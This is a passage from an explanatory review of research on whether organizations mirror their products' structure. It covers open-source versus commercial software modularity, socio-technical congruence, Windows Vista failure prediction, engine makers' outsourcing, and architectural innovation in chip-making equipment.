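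There are at least two other explanations. Spreadsheets may need more connections than other programs, since StarCalc has the highest propagation cost of the commercial products. The product may also have shaped the organization. The number of people contributing to Gnumeric in a year fell from over 50 to between 10 and 15, and MacCormack and colleagues acknowledge that its interconnected design may have contributed to this, because a newcomer had to understand so much of the code.

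#### Other reasons for the difference

Open-source projects often start after a type of product has matured, so their designers can learn from earlier products. The version of MyBooks in the comparison dates from the early 1990s, while GnuCash began in 1997. Age is less likely to explain the difference between Linux and Solaris, because both projects began in the early 1990s and drew on the older Unix system.

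The products may also differ in function. Two word processors with about 800 files each can have different features, and MacCormack and colleagues didn't compare features directly.

Companies and open-source projects also differ in purpose. A company may accept extra connections between files to make its product faster, while the founder of an open-source project may avoid them so that strangers can contribute. The architecture would then reflect what the designers wanted, even if communication patterns had no effect on it.

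Finally, volunteers may join only the projects whose code is already modular. MacCormack and colleagues think this selection plays a critical role. It would make successful open products differ from commercial ones even if both kinds of organization initially wrote equally modular code. Their sample can't rule this out because it omits open projects that failed to attract enough people. A company started AbiWord in 1998 and volunteers took over when the company closed a year later, so some of its modularity may date from its commercial period.

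The pairs are good evidence that function doesn't determine a product's structure, since the differences are large and consistent. They are much weaker evidence about which feature of an organization matters, because the open projects differed from the companies in pay, location, authority and goals all at once.

A practical lesson from the study, whatever the cause, is that a firm needs to examine its code to know how modular its software is. MacCormack and colleagues report that the commercial managers they worked with almost always believed their designs were highly modular. Indirect dependencies don't appear in the diagrams managers draw.

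### Mozilla's redesign

An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), compared Linux with the Mozilla web browser before and after a redesign. The first version of Mozilla, whose code came from Netscape, was less modular than Linux, as the mirroring hypothesis predicts. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than both the first version and Linux.

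This comparison avoids some of the problems with the matched pairs, because Mozilla remained a web browser with much the same history before and after the redesign. It shows that developers can deliberately change a product's architecture, and that code from a company doesn't have to keep the structure the company gave it.

The organization may still have influenced Mozilla's redesign. Netscape had opened the code to outside contributors in 1998, and a more modular browser would be easier for them to work on. The organization changed first and the product followed, which is the order Conway's argument predicts and the reverse of what Colfer and Baldwin found in their seven studies of whole industries. But Conway's mechanism was a lack of communication between designers, whereas Mozilla's developers set out to remove existing connections in the code.

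To separate the two influences, researchers would need a product that moved to a different organization without a planned redesign, or a redesign inside an organization that stayed the same. The 2006 study concludes that companies releasing their code are likely to fail unless the product has an "architecture for participation". If so, opening the organization isn't enough to make the product modular, at least not quickly enough to attract contributors.

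### Measuring whether the right developers talk

Propagation cost describes only the product. Marcelo Cataldo, James Herbsleb and Kathleen Carley helped develop a measure called *socio-technical congruence*, which compares the product with the communication among individual developers. It first calculates who needs to coordinate with whom:

C_R = T_A T_D T_Aᵀ

T_A records which developers work on which files, T_D records which files depend on which others, and T_Aᵀ is T_A with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying T_A by T_D and then by T_Aᵀ gives C_R, which has one row and one column for each developer.

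Suppose Mia works on files A and B from the earlier chain, and Tom works on C:

| T_A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mia** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Tom** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| T_D | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying T_A by T_D adds up the dependencies of each developer's files, which gives (1, 2, 1) for Mia and (0, 0, 1) for Tom. Multiplying by T_Aᵀ then assigns those dependencies to the people who work on the files:

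| C_R | Mia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| **Mia** | 3 | 1 |
| **Tom** | 0 | 1 |

The 1 in Mia's row and Tom's column means that one of her files depends on one of his, since B calls C. The 0 in Tom's row and Mia's column means that none of his files depend on hers. The diagonal doesn't matter because nobody has to coordinate with themselves. A's dependency on B also creates no coordination requirement, since Mia works on both files.

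Congruence is the share of these requirements that actual communication meets. This example has only one requirement, so congruence is 1 if the records show that Mia and Tom communicated and 0 if they don't. If a larger project had 50 requirements and communication met 30 of them, congruence would be 0.6.

The coordination requirements depend on how the team divides the files. If Mia worked on A and C and Tom worked on B, there would be two requirements instead of one, because A depends on B and B depends on C. A manager could therefore raise congruence either by getting more people to talk or by dividing the files so that fewer dependencies cross between people.

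A team can score high while communicating inefficiently, because unnecessary conversations don't lower the score. A project in which everyone talks to everyone has perfect congruence, however much time that takes. According to *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, the original measure also treats all links as equal. Two developers who share fifty dependencies and exchange one message count the same as two who share one dependency and talk every day. A later version can weight links differently.

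#### Effects on speed and failures

In *Socio-Technical Congruence*, Cataldo, Herbsleb and Carley (2008) found that developers resolved change requests significantly faster when their communication matched their coordination needs. This result depended much less on dependencies identified from function calls and shared data than on *logical dependencies*, which link files that developers have often changed together.

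This makes their results harder to combine with those from the matched pairs, because MacCormack and colleagues counted only function calls. If calls are a poor guide to who needs to talk, a product with a low propagation cost may still require a lot of coordination.

Logical dependencies have a different weakness, because they come from the past behaviour of the organization under study. A developer who regularly submits unrelated changes together will create the appearance of a dependency that doesn't exist. The measure may also miss a dependency between two files that nobody has noticed, which is the kind that causes trouble.

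*Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) extended the analysis to software failures, using large projects at two companies. Unmet coordination requirements were associated with more failures, and higher congruence was associated with better productivity. Because the pattern appeared at both companies, it is less likely to reflect one firm's habits.

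Neither study was an experiment. Developers may find it easier to identify the right colleague when a change is simple, and simple changes take less time and cause fewer failures. The literature review *Assessing the impact of socio-technical congruence in software development* describes raising congruence as a well-known way to overcome coordination problems. A company could test this directly by calculating unmet coordination requirements each week, telling a random half of the affected developers whom to contact, and comparing their results with those of the other half.

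A project's average congruence may also hide brief coordination problems. *Development Bursts, Socio-Technical Congruence, and Delivery* argues that research on congruence risks overlooking short periods of major technical change, when more people take part and coordination is most strained. A project with good congruence for most of the year could still run into trouble in the two weeks when a central interface changes.

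The version history is also less informative if developers use AI tools to write much of their code. The developer recorded as submitting a file may not know why the code was written that way. Talking to them would still count as meeting a coordination requirement, even if they couldn't explain the code.

### Failures in Windows Vista

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tested whether organizational data could predict which parts of Microsoft's Windows Vista would fail. They studied 3,404 *binaries*, the compiled files that make up the system. Several thousand engineers had worked on these files, which contained over 50 million lines of code.

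They combined the version history with Microsoft's staff records to calculate eight measures for each binary. Three are counts: how many current employees had edited it, how many of its editors had left the company, and how many edits they had made in total. The other five describe how widely the work was spread across the organization. In one example, a binary has 250 edits, of which 200 come from one division, 40 from a second and 10 from a third. The main division's share is 80%, and two divisions count as substantial contributors because each made more than 10% of the edits. Another measure is the level in the hierarchy of the manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits. A lower level means more concentrated ownership.

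The researchers fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest were failure-prone, based on failures in the first six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random splits. They also built five models from more traditional measures:

| Model based on | Precision | Recall | False alarms for every 100 failure-prone binaries |
|---|---|---|---|
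| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% | 13 |
| Code churn (how much and how often the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% | 22 |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% | 17 |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% | 24 |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% | 11 |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 22 |

Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged. The last column is calculated from these two figures. The organizational model found more of the failure-prone binaries than any other model. Only the test-coverage model raised fewer false alarms, but it missed nearly half of the failure-prone binaries.

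The lead over code churn is modest, and some of it may have little to do with organization. Both models include the number of edits, which would probably predict failures even if one person had made them all. Comparing the models without edit counts would show more clearly how much the staff records add.

Good predictions also don't show that the organization caused the failures. Difficult code may attract more engineers and more edits, and then fail because it is difficult. Giving it to a single team wouldn't make it simpler. All the training and test binaries came from one product, so the study doesn't establish that the model would work for another release or company. Nagappan and colleagues do report, from an analysis of part of the data, that a team of 30 engineers with three levels of management should be large enough for the method.

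The study by Nagappan and colleagues doesn't test mirroring, though it is often cited alongside Conway's Law. Its organizational measures describe who worked on each binary, not whether those people talked to the engineers whose code it depended on. One small team might own a binary and never speak to the teams that use it, while a binary edited by three divisions might be well organized if all three rely on it. The study had data on both dependencies and organization but put them in separate models. A test of mirroring would combine them, for example by counting each binary's dependencies on code from distant parts of the company.

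In *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) studied geographic distance in the same product. They compared failures in Vista components built by engineers in one place with failures in components built across several. The difference was negligible, and it shrank further after they adjusted for the number of developers on each component. Location was one of many differences between the open projects and companies in the matched pairs, so this result gives some reason to look first at the others. However, the study covered a single company, where engineers in different cities shared managers, tools and procedures, which volunteers on an open project may not.

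## When organizations do well without mirroring

The engineers who built Windows Vista worked in different cities but for the same company. Some organizations separate dependent work much further, giving it to different companies or to volunteers who have never met, and still do well. The dependencies remain, but people handle them by other means, which usually have drawbacks of their own.

### Knowing more than the firm makes

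Some aircraft engine makers buy the systems that control their engines. In the 1980s these systems changed from hydromechanical to digital electronic. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) use this change to explain why firms often know about components they don't make. They argue that a firm needs this knowledge because the technologies in its product improve at different rates and the parts interact in unpredicted ways. A *systems integrator* is a firm that buys many of its components but knows enough about them to coordinate the suppliers and make the parts work together.

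*Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) treats buying a part and giving up knowledge of it as separate decisions. It cites laptops as an example of uneven progress, because their processors have improved much faster than their batteries. Even if a laptop maker buys both from suppliers that follow every interface exactly, it still needs someone to notice that the battery now limits the whole machine.

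Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, compares the three companies that held about 90% of the world market for large jet engines, which he calls A, B and C. Company C had always bought its controls at arm's length. It was slower than its rivals to follow the shift to digital electronics and had trouble fitting the new controls to its engines. It built up its own research, formed long-term partnerships with university departments from 1990, and eventually caught up without taking over a supplier.

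Company C's patents covered the control system's components, their behaviour and the system's overall arrangement, although Prencipe reports that the company neither designed nor made any of the components. It did write the core software that governs the engine, so it used some of this knowledge in its own work.

Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, disputes the history behind this argument. Engine makers had gradually introduced electronic controls during the supposedly hydromechanical period. Engines improved greatly in the 1960s and 1970s, controls in the 1980s, and engines again in the 1990s. Mukai concludes that neither the rate of change nor the predictability of the interactions explains why the ties between engine makers and suppliers loosened. Even if Mukai is right, this barely weakens the case for keeping broad knowledge.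 If engines and controls advance in turn, a firm that loses its knowledge of one will probably need it again later.

### A gearbox that everyone thought was simple

The external gearbox seemed to need much less attention than the controls. It relied on stable technologies, and engineers understood its connection to the engine well enough to leave its design and manufacture to specialists. Then, in the early 1990s, the three companies launched much more powerful engines for the Boeing 777. Company A worked with a supplier that shared the financial risk, and the two firms' teams sat together. Company B used an internal supplier, and Company C signed an ordinary contract.

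The gearboxes of A and C had problems, while B's engine performed well. In one case, poor lubrication made bearings seize, and two airlines had to ground their Airbus A330s. In another, an airline suspended long flights over the Atlantic after detectors found debris from the bearings. Prencipe argues that this happened because A and C had stopped developing gearboxes and had not kept the knowledge needed to fit one to an engine. The new engines were so large that old assumptions about how the two connect no longer held. Company C's technical director told him, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!"

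Company A's failure is more interesting because it had a close tie exactly where the dependency was. People can share an office and still not know what to ask each other, so a direct tie is not always enough.

Three companies are a small sample, and B's engine may have been easier to build. The patent evidence is mixed. Prencipe divides each company's share of the industry's patents in one field by its share in all fields, so a company with 10% of the gearbox patents and 20% of all patents would score 0.5. Company C's gearbox score fell below 1 after outsourcing and B's rose, which fits his explanation. But A's score stayed roughly stable, so the claim that A lost its knowledge rests mainly on the interviews.

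### Partial mirroring and its price

Colfer and Baldwin use the term *partial mirroring* for firms that divide their tasks along the lines of the product but whose knowledge extends beyond those tasks. The gearbox shows why firms may need this broader knowledge even when a product is modular. An interface covers the dependencies that mattered in earlier designs, but other dependencies can become important when the product gets larger or faster.

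Brusoni and Prencipe suggest when the extra knowledge is worth having:

| | Interactions between parts are predictable | Interactions between parts are unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Component technology changes slowly** | Buy parts on the market (trolleys) | Buy parts but keep broad knowledge (cars) |
| **Component technology changes quickly** | Buy from specialists but keep broad knowledge (pharmaceuticals) | Use one firm, or very close long-term suppliers (mobile phone systems) |

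But a firm may not know which column it is in. In 1990, most engineers would probably have put the gearbox in the top left cell.

A firm that maintains its knowledge of parts made by others has to pay for staff and research it could do without in an ordinary year. Prencipe describes one way to limit the expense. An engine maker can write only the requirements for a control system in one programme, then do most of the development in a later one so that its engineers don't lose the skill.

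Cutting all spending on in-house expertise can hurt a company that outsources its design work. In the mid-1980s, chemical companies began leaving much of their plant design to specialized engineering firms. The equations that engineers use to balance mass and energy span the whole plant, even though builders assemble it from standard units made by different suppliers, which makes the design seem easy to outsource. In *Problem solving and the co-ordination of innovative activities*, Brusoni and Pavitt (2003) report that chemical companies that kept no expertise in the critical steps became poor clients because they couldn't specify what they needed or step in when something went wrong.

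Brusoni and Pavitt also compare projects by cost growth, time spent on engineering and construction, and time needed to start up the plant. Projects that gave contractors full responsibility from the earliest stages did worst. Those that the chemical companies ran entirely by themselves had unremarkable results. The best results came from teams that brought contractors and chemical companies together early and were led by whoever had the most relevant expertise. Companies with better engineers may also have been more likely to choose this arrangement, which could explain some of the difference.

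They explain the result by how engineers design. To decide how to divide the plant, engineers have to judge whether each part is feasible, and for the difficult parts that takes detailed calculation. A company that hands over all the detailed work therefore also loses much of its ability to divide the plant well.

### Working on a design that everyone can see and test

Open-source projects depart further from mirroring than engine makers do, because contributors may have no employer, contract or workplace in common. Colfer and Baldwin explain that these projects coordinate through *actionable transparency*. Contributors can see and understand the current design, change it themselves, and quickly find out whether the change works.

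In the example of the three files, A calls B and B calls C. Tom wants to make C faster but has never spoken to Mia, who wrote A and B. He can read all three files, change his own copy of C, and run the tests. If A's test fails, he learns within minutes that A depends on what he changed, and he can repair his change or drop it. If the problem appears only after he submits the change, someone else can restore the earlier version. Tom and Mia are coordinating through the code itself, which Colfer and Baldwin call *stigmergy*, a term also used for how social insects coordinate.

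FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, is a documented case of success without mirroring. Spinellis found in 2006 that developers in different parts of the world contributed to the same module on the same day. Some programming contests let competitors copy and alter one another's code. One researcher described a winning entry as the "tangled effort of dozens of people", although the competitors didn't have to cooperate.

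Tests can't replace every conversation. If Tom and Mia both start redesigning the link between B and C, neither can learn the other's plans by testing the current version. So Colfer and Baldwin limit stigmergy to tasks where people can choose well without exchanging information. For larger changes, most open projects rely on a small core of developers who communicate often. Contributors to the GNU project also used mailing lists and instant messages, often in real time. Such projects do have direct ties, though these may last only while people work on a particular problem.

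Openness has drawbacks too. The project gives up secrecy, and someone has to write the tests and review the changes. Openness is also harder to apply to physical products, because a stranger can't try out a new turbine blade as easily as a new line of code, although simulation and 3D printing help.

Reviewing is especially demanding when the contributor is a stranger. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust and could by then publish releases. Part of the malicious code was disguised as test data in the public repository, but the script that activated it was only in the release packages. Freund began investigating because remote logins were taking about half a second too long. The case shows that a design may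 be open to everyone without anyone checking it properly, though one case doesn't show that open projects are less secure than companies.

### Building a modular product inside one firm

A single firm can also break the mirror deliberately, by having a closely connected group design a product with loosely connected parts. Colfer and Baldwin observe, however, that colleagues who can easily talk and help one another tend to ignore the boundaries between modules, until the modules merge into one large interconnected system.

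At Black & Decker, people from several departments worked together intensively on a common platform for power tools, which let the company make a wide range of tools from standard components. Such a platform takes a lot of work before the first product appears, and it restricts the designers who use it afterwards. If a drill and a sander have to share a motor, it probably won't suit both perfectly.

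Colfer and Baldwin count this as evidence against Conway's claim that a design must copy its designers' communication. The finished platform's structure does look very different from the team's. But during the design work, the departments had to settle how every tool would use the shared components, so they had good reason to talk. Their conversations might have closely matched the dependencies still unsettled at that stage.

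A firm that skips this stage takes a considerable risk. In the 1990s and early 2000s, several car makers tried to hand the design and testing of whole modules to suppliers. In a study that Colfer and Baldwin discuss, John Paul MacDuffie contrasts Ford, which moved quickly and failed, with Hyundai, which moved slowly and seemed to be succeeding. He attributes the difference to the long work of finding and resolving dependencies before separating the modules. Ford and Hyundai differ in many other ways, but his explanation also fits the gearbox failures.

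### Close relationships between firms

The other kind of deliberate mirror-breaking keeps the dependencies but splits the interdependent work between firms. The firms then need to cooperate on matters that no contract can fully specify. They can do so through a *relational contract*, an understanding that both sides keep because they value the continuing relationship, even where no court would enforce it.

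The economic version of the idea comes down to a comparison. Suppose a supplier could gain *G* once by acting in bad faith, for example by hiding a flaw, but would then lose future business worth *V* a year. If it values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's, it does better to keep faith when

G < δV / (1 − δ)

With *V* at $5 million and δ at 0.9, the future business is worth $45 million, so the supplier wouldn't cheat for a gain of $30 million. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the relationship will end anyway, δ is effectively 0.81 and the future business is worth only about $21 million, so the same supplier would gain by cheating. The calculation leaves out friendship, reputation and a sense of obligation, which Colfer and Baldwin say can also hold such relationships together.

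Good faith doesn't help if the two sides misunderstand each other. Chrysler first outsourced the windshield wipers of the Jeep Cherokee as a module, with explicit specifications that seemed complete. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the companies had to start again. On the second attempt, their engineers met face to face and spoke by telephone every day, and the design succeeded.

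These relationships take time and money to build. Toyota, Honda and Nissan taught their own methods at their suppliers' factories and set rules for sharing the financial gains. Much of this investment may be worthless if the partners separate. The partner also has to want the relationship. Polaroid tried to develop the film and batteries for its SX-70 camera with suppliers, but found them unresponsive and ended up making both itself.

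Whether Chrysler's wiper project succeeded without mirroring depends on what counts as a tie. The project was unmirrored throughout if a tie means having the same employer. If a tie means regular communication, the first attempt was unmirrored and failed, while the second was mirrored and succeeded.

### Dependencies that emerge after the interfaces are fixed

Several studies report that modular products need more coordination than the hypothesis seems to predict. *Breaking Mirror for the Customers* (Leo, 2022) reports that Staudenmayer, Tripsas and Tucci (2005) found dependencies between component teams emerging throughout development, even though the firms had standardized the interfaces beforehand. It also cites Zirpoli and Becker's work on cars (2011) as evidence that coordination problems continue and that detailed knowledge of how modules interact is important. A car's noise and vibration,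 for example, depend on the body, chassis, engine and drive-train together, so four suppliers can each meet their specifications and still produce an unpleasant car.

Leo studied 173 firms that build computer systems on Intel's x86 standard. Ready-made components were available for nearly everything these firms needed, so the mirroring hypothesis predicts that all of them would buy those components. But firms whose customers demanded high performance or reliability were less likely to buy them. Leo attributes this to the need to fine-tune the whole system, for example by adjusting a busy website's network and database settings together.

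An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible when every part follows the standard. Suppose the network and the database each have a low and a high setting. The system handles 100 requests a second if both are low, 80 if only one is high, and 130 if both are high. The interface guarantees that the parts will connect in all four combinations, but the best setting for the database still depends on the network's.

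These findings therefore refute the idea that standard interfaces remove the need for coordination. The mirroring hypothesis survives because there were real dependencies outside the interface, which the researchers or managers hadn't counted. If anything, a firm that keeps its engineers in close contact to handle those dependencies is mirroring its product. Leo's evidence is also indirect, since a firm may avoid ready-made components for reasons unrelated to coordination, such as protecting a trade secret.

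Cabigiosu and Camuffo's study of air conditioning (2012) also suggests that counting interfaces isn't enough. Leo says the study showed that mirroring depends on how stable the product's architecture is. Colfer and Baldwin cite it among studies in which buyers and suppliers communicate more about complex or novel components than about others in the same product. That is roughly what to expect if people talk most about dependencies they don't yet understand.

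This defence has the same weakness as the exemption for dependencies that people already understand. If two teams talk for no apparent reason, a supporter can always suggest a hidden dependency. Researchers could prevent this by testing for dependencies before looking at who talks to whom. They would change one component within the range its interface allows and check whether the best setting of another component changes.

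If people on either side of a dependency that no written rule covers communicated no more than anyone else, that would be evidence against the claim that organizations correspond to their products. If the work of such pairs had no more faults when they never communicated than when they did, that would be evidence against the claim that correspondence improves results.

Open-source software comes closest to being such a counterexample. Three studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review found neither strict partitions in the code nor a match between groups of developers and particular modules. If reading one another's code counted as a tie between developers, as a supporter could argue, nearly every pair could have one, because anyone can read everything in an open project. The hypothesis would then no longer predict who works with whom.

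## What happens when a product's interaction structure changes

A firm's teams can stop matching its product even if the firm never reorganizes, because the product's dependencies can change. The aircraft gearboxes that failed in the 1990s were a familiar component, but they had to work with much larger engines than before. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explain why experienced firms are often bad at noticing such changes. One of their examples is Xerox, which invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s, competitors introduced smaller, more reliable copiers that required little new science. Xerox took almost eight years to introduce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time.

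### Changing the parts or changing the links

Henderson and Clark separate a component's core concept, such as using an electric motor to turn a fan, from the product's *architecture*, the way its components work together. An innovation can change either of these, both or neither:

| | Links between components stay the same | Links between components change |
|---|---|---|
| **Core concepts stay the same** | Incremental (a ceiling fan gets a more powerful motor) | Architectural (a maker of ceiling fans introduces a portable fan) |
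| **Core concepts change** | Modular (a telephone gets a digital dialling device instead of an analog one) | Radical (central air conditioning replaces the fan) |

They treat these as matters of degree. An architectural innovation often begins with a change to one component, such as a smaller motor, which then affects the other parts in new ways. The smaller motor is still an electric motor, which the firm's engineers know how to build.

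A fan maker that moves into central air conditioning can see that it needs people who understand refrigerants. If it moves into portable fans instead, it already has experts on every part, so it may not realize that it has anything to learn.

### How new dependencies fall between teams

Suppose the fan maker has two teams, one for the motor and housing and one for the blade and control. In its ceiling fan, the housing muffles the motor but also traps its heat. The blade's length limits the safe speed, the speed settings affect which blade shape works best, and the control has to suit the motor. With these invented links, the interaction matrix is:

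| Ceiling fan | Motor | Housing | Blade | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Motor** | x | x | | |
| **Housing** | x | x | | |
| **Blade** | | | x | x |
| **Control** | x | | x | x |

In the portable fan, the motor sits in the open and needs no muffling, and the short blade is safe at any speed. However, a small motor can turn only a small blade, and a powerful blade can tip over a light housing:

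| Portable fan | Motor | Housing | Blade | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Motor** | x | | x | |
| **Housing** | | x | x | |
| **Blade** | x | x | x | |
| **Control** | x | | | x |

The ceiling fan and the portable fan have the same four parts, and each has five dependencies among its parts. Under the firm's partition, only one dependency crosses between groups in the ceiling fan, but all five do in the portable fan. Grouping the motor with the control and the blade with the housing would reduce the portable fan's number to two.

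The firm may not see a reason to regroup. Henderson and Clark argue that once an industry settles on a *dominant design*, firms stop comparing architectures and concentrate on improving components. Their knowledge of how the components link then becomes part of their routines. The motor and housing engineers meet every week. The control engineers learn to pay attention to the motor's torque and power and ignore details such as its materials. When a fan is noisy, everyone checks the motor and housing first. These habits save time as long as the product stays the same, and people can follow them without remembering the reasons for them.

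In the 1970s, engineers at one car maker designed an engine hood using a new, stronger steel that allowed thinner panels. They followed their traditional methods, which had always worked with ordinary steel, although nobody quite knew why. In tests, the hood vibrated with the engine.

Counting cut dependencies may understate the problem, because teams that do communicate may still exchange the wrong information. Even if the fan maker's two teams met weekly, the blade engineers might ask about the motor's power but not its weight. An interaction matrix records that the motor affects the blade, but not what the blade engineers need to know about the motor.

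New firms also have to learn how the portable fan's parts interact, but they can organize around those interactions from the start. An established firm has to work out which of its habits no longer suit the product while it is still using the others.

### Five generations of chip-making equipment

Henderson and Clark examined this argument by studying the makers of photolithographic aligners. Chip makers print a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and may repeat this up to twenty times for one chip. The aligner positions the mask and wafer and holds them in place during each exposure.

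Henderson and Clark collected the research costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986. They also interviewed over a hundred people and sent them written histories of the firms to correct. The technology went through five generations:

| Generation | How it works | Links that became critical | Leading firm and its share | Previous leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | The mask touches the wafer | – | Cobilt, 44% | – |
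| Proximity | A narrow gap separates them | Gap-setting mechanism and the other components | Canon, 67% | none listed |
| Scanner | Mirrors scan the mask's image onto the wafer | Lens and the other components | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | 21% |
| First stepper | A lens projects the image onto one part of the wafer after another | Lens and light source; moving stage and alignment system | GCA, 55% | 10% |
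| Second stepper | The machine aligns itself at each site and has larger lenses | Lens and mechanical system | Nikon, 70% | 12% |

(The shares are of each generation's total sales up to 1986, adjusted for inflation. The second steppers were still new then, so their shares are the least settled.)

The core technologies hardly changed, yet a different firm led each generation. In nearly every case, the established firm had invested heavily in the next generation with little success. Canon was a partial exception, keeping a fifth of the scanner market after leading in proximity aligners. The lead also changed once without a new architecture. Kulicke and Soffa introduced the first successful contact aligner in 1965 and held nearly all of a very small market for nine years, but by 1974 Cobilt and Kasper had overtaken it.

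### Kasper and Canon

By 1973, Kasper Instruments supplied about half of the market for contact aligners. In five years, its engineers had reduced the smallest pattern the machines could print from fifteen microns to five.

Contact aligners could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. In 1973, Kasper introduced the first contact aligner that could also leave a gap between the mask and the wafer. Using the gap meant printing less fine detail, because light spreads out in it, but chip makers could expect to ruin fewer wafers.

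In a contact aligner, the gap-setting mechanism only separates the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up. They touch during exposure, which makes it easy to keep them parallel, so the mechanism's accuracy hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask precisely at the right height and parallel to the wafer throughout the exposure. Its accuracy depends as much on how it fits into the rest of the machine as on its own design.

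Kasper treated the new aligner as a routine extension of its product line and only slightly modified the old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed customers' wafer processing errors, which had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners, and spent little time improving the mechanism. Nearly half of the aligners it sold from 1974 had the proximity feature, but customers rarely used it.

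Canon then brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism. A team at Kasper evaluated the aligner by the criteria they used for Kasper's own machines and concluded that it was "merely a copy". Canon's aligner made proximity printing common in the late 1970s. Kasper's sales declined until the company left the industry in 1981.

Henderson and Clark acknowledge that Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment, high-volume manufacturing and frequent changes of top management. Its problem was not purely architectural, because it also needed to learn how to build a better gap mechanism. The case is good evidence that engineers can overlook what used to be unimportant, but weaker evidence that team boundaries were to blame.

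GCA's loss to Nikon is closer to the fan example. GCA grouped its engineers by component, and communication between its departments followed the structure of the first-generation stepper. Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted into the rest of the machine, and few people at GCA were responsible for understanding such links. GCA at first called Nikon's machine a copy, and even after it recognized the threat, it couldn't match Nikon's performance.

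Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how the individual components of steppers would improve, but underestimated how much better the machines would become when lenses and light-sensitive coatings improved together. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) describes a similar mistake about optical lithography as a whole. People took so much of the existing technology for granted that its current performance looked like an absolute limit.

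These accounts rely partly on interviews from 1987 and 1988, when people already knew which firms had succeeded. Henderson and Clark also assume, without testing, that a firm's knowledge and communication channels come to mirror its product. For a stricter test, one could record which engineers talked to each other before a new product generation appeared, then check whether later faults occurred where communication was missing.

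### Weak incentives and less productive research

Economists have another explanation for why established firms lose. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year from its current machine, and a new machine would earn $12 million but end sales of the old one. The firm would gain only $2 million a year by developing it, while a newcomer would gain the full $12 million. The newcomer therefore has more reason to invest, even if both are equally good at research.

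*Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (Henderson, 1993) used the aligner data to separate low investment from low research productivity. Managers who expect poor results from research may spend less on it, so a researcher who looked only at their spending could mistake an organizational problem for a weak incentive to invest.

An innovation is radical in the economic sense if it displaces the old product, and in the organizational sense if it makes the firm's existing skills obsolete. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, every innovation in the data was incremental in the economic sense, but some were radical in the organizational sense. Under the economic theory, established firms therefore had no reason to underinvest.

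Henderson found that established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental innovation, as the theory predicts. But when established firms tried to exploit radical innovation, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers'. Weak incentives alone can't explain why the same effort would achieve less. Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014), in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*, quote her conclusion that established firms seem to have anticipated their lower productivity, and so invested no more than newcomers in organizationally radical projects.

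The architectural account predicts lower productivity, but a firm can also get poor results because it chooses a design to suit its existing business. Wu and colleagues develop this explanation in a mathematical model and give the example of NCR, which made cash registers and bought an early computer company in 1953. Managers pressed the acquired company to redesign a binary computer to use decimal arithmetic, partly because binary machines frightened NCR's salesmen. Similarly, Polaroid wanted its digital camera to print on instant film, which the company was good at making.

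These firms may have fully understood the dependencies in their products. Kasper is harder to explain this way, because it sold to the same kind of customer as Canon and had no obvious reason in its sales force or factories to keep a poor gap mechanism.

### When the boundaries lie between companies

At GCA, the new dependencies fell between departments that one manager could have reorganized. Such dependencies are harder to deal with when the parts come from different firms. Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki called this a *modularity trap* in 2001, using disk drives as their example.

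Drive makers could at first buy the heads that read the disks from specialist suppliers and combine them with other companies' parts. In the early 1990s, IBM introduced magnetoresistive heads, which sense data through changes in electrical resistance and depend on the design of the disk and electronics more than earlier heads did. A company that bought these parts separately now needed to understand how they affected one another, but had few people who could. IBM designed many of the parts itself, but it also had one of the largest research organizations in the industry, so its lead may not have come from how the work was divided between companies.

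The trap is a reason not to read too much into the seven industries in Colfer and Baldwin's review that broke up after their products became more modular, because products can become less modular again. Chesbrough's later chapter, *Towards a dynamics of modularity* (2005), adds that firms find it hard to escape such traps and that their own past choices can make the traps worse. Still, MacDuffie (2013) observes that some firms bring part of the design or production back in-house when coordinating outsourced tasks reveals unexpected interdependencies. A firm can do this more easily if it has kept its knowledge of the parts it buys, as the systems integrators among engine makers have.

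The mirroring hypothesis predicts that the more modular a component is, the more loosely its buyer and supplier will be connected. In *When the mirror gets misted up*, Furlan, Cabigiosu and Camuffo (2014) find that in air conditioning this did not hold for components whose technology was changing.

This casts some doubt on the modular cell of Henderson and Clark's table, because a buyer and supplier may have to talk just to find out whether a new component has changed the links between components.

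### Customers who don't want the new product

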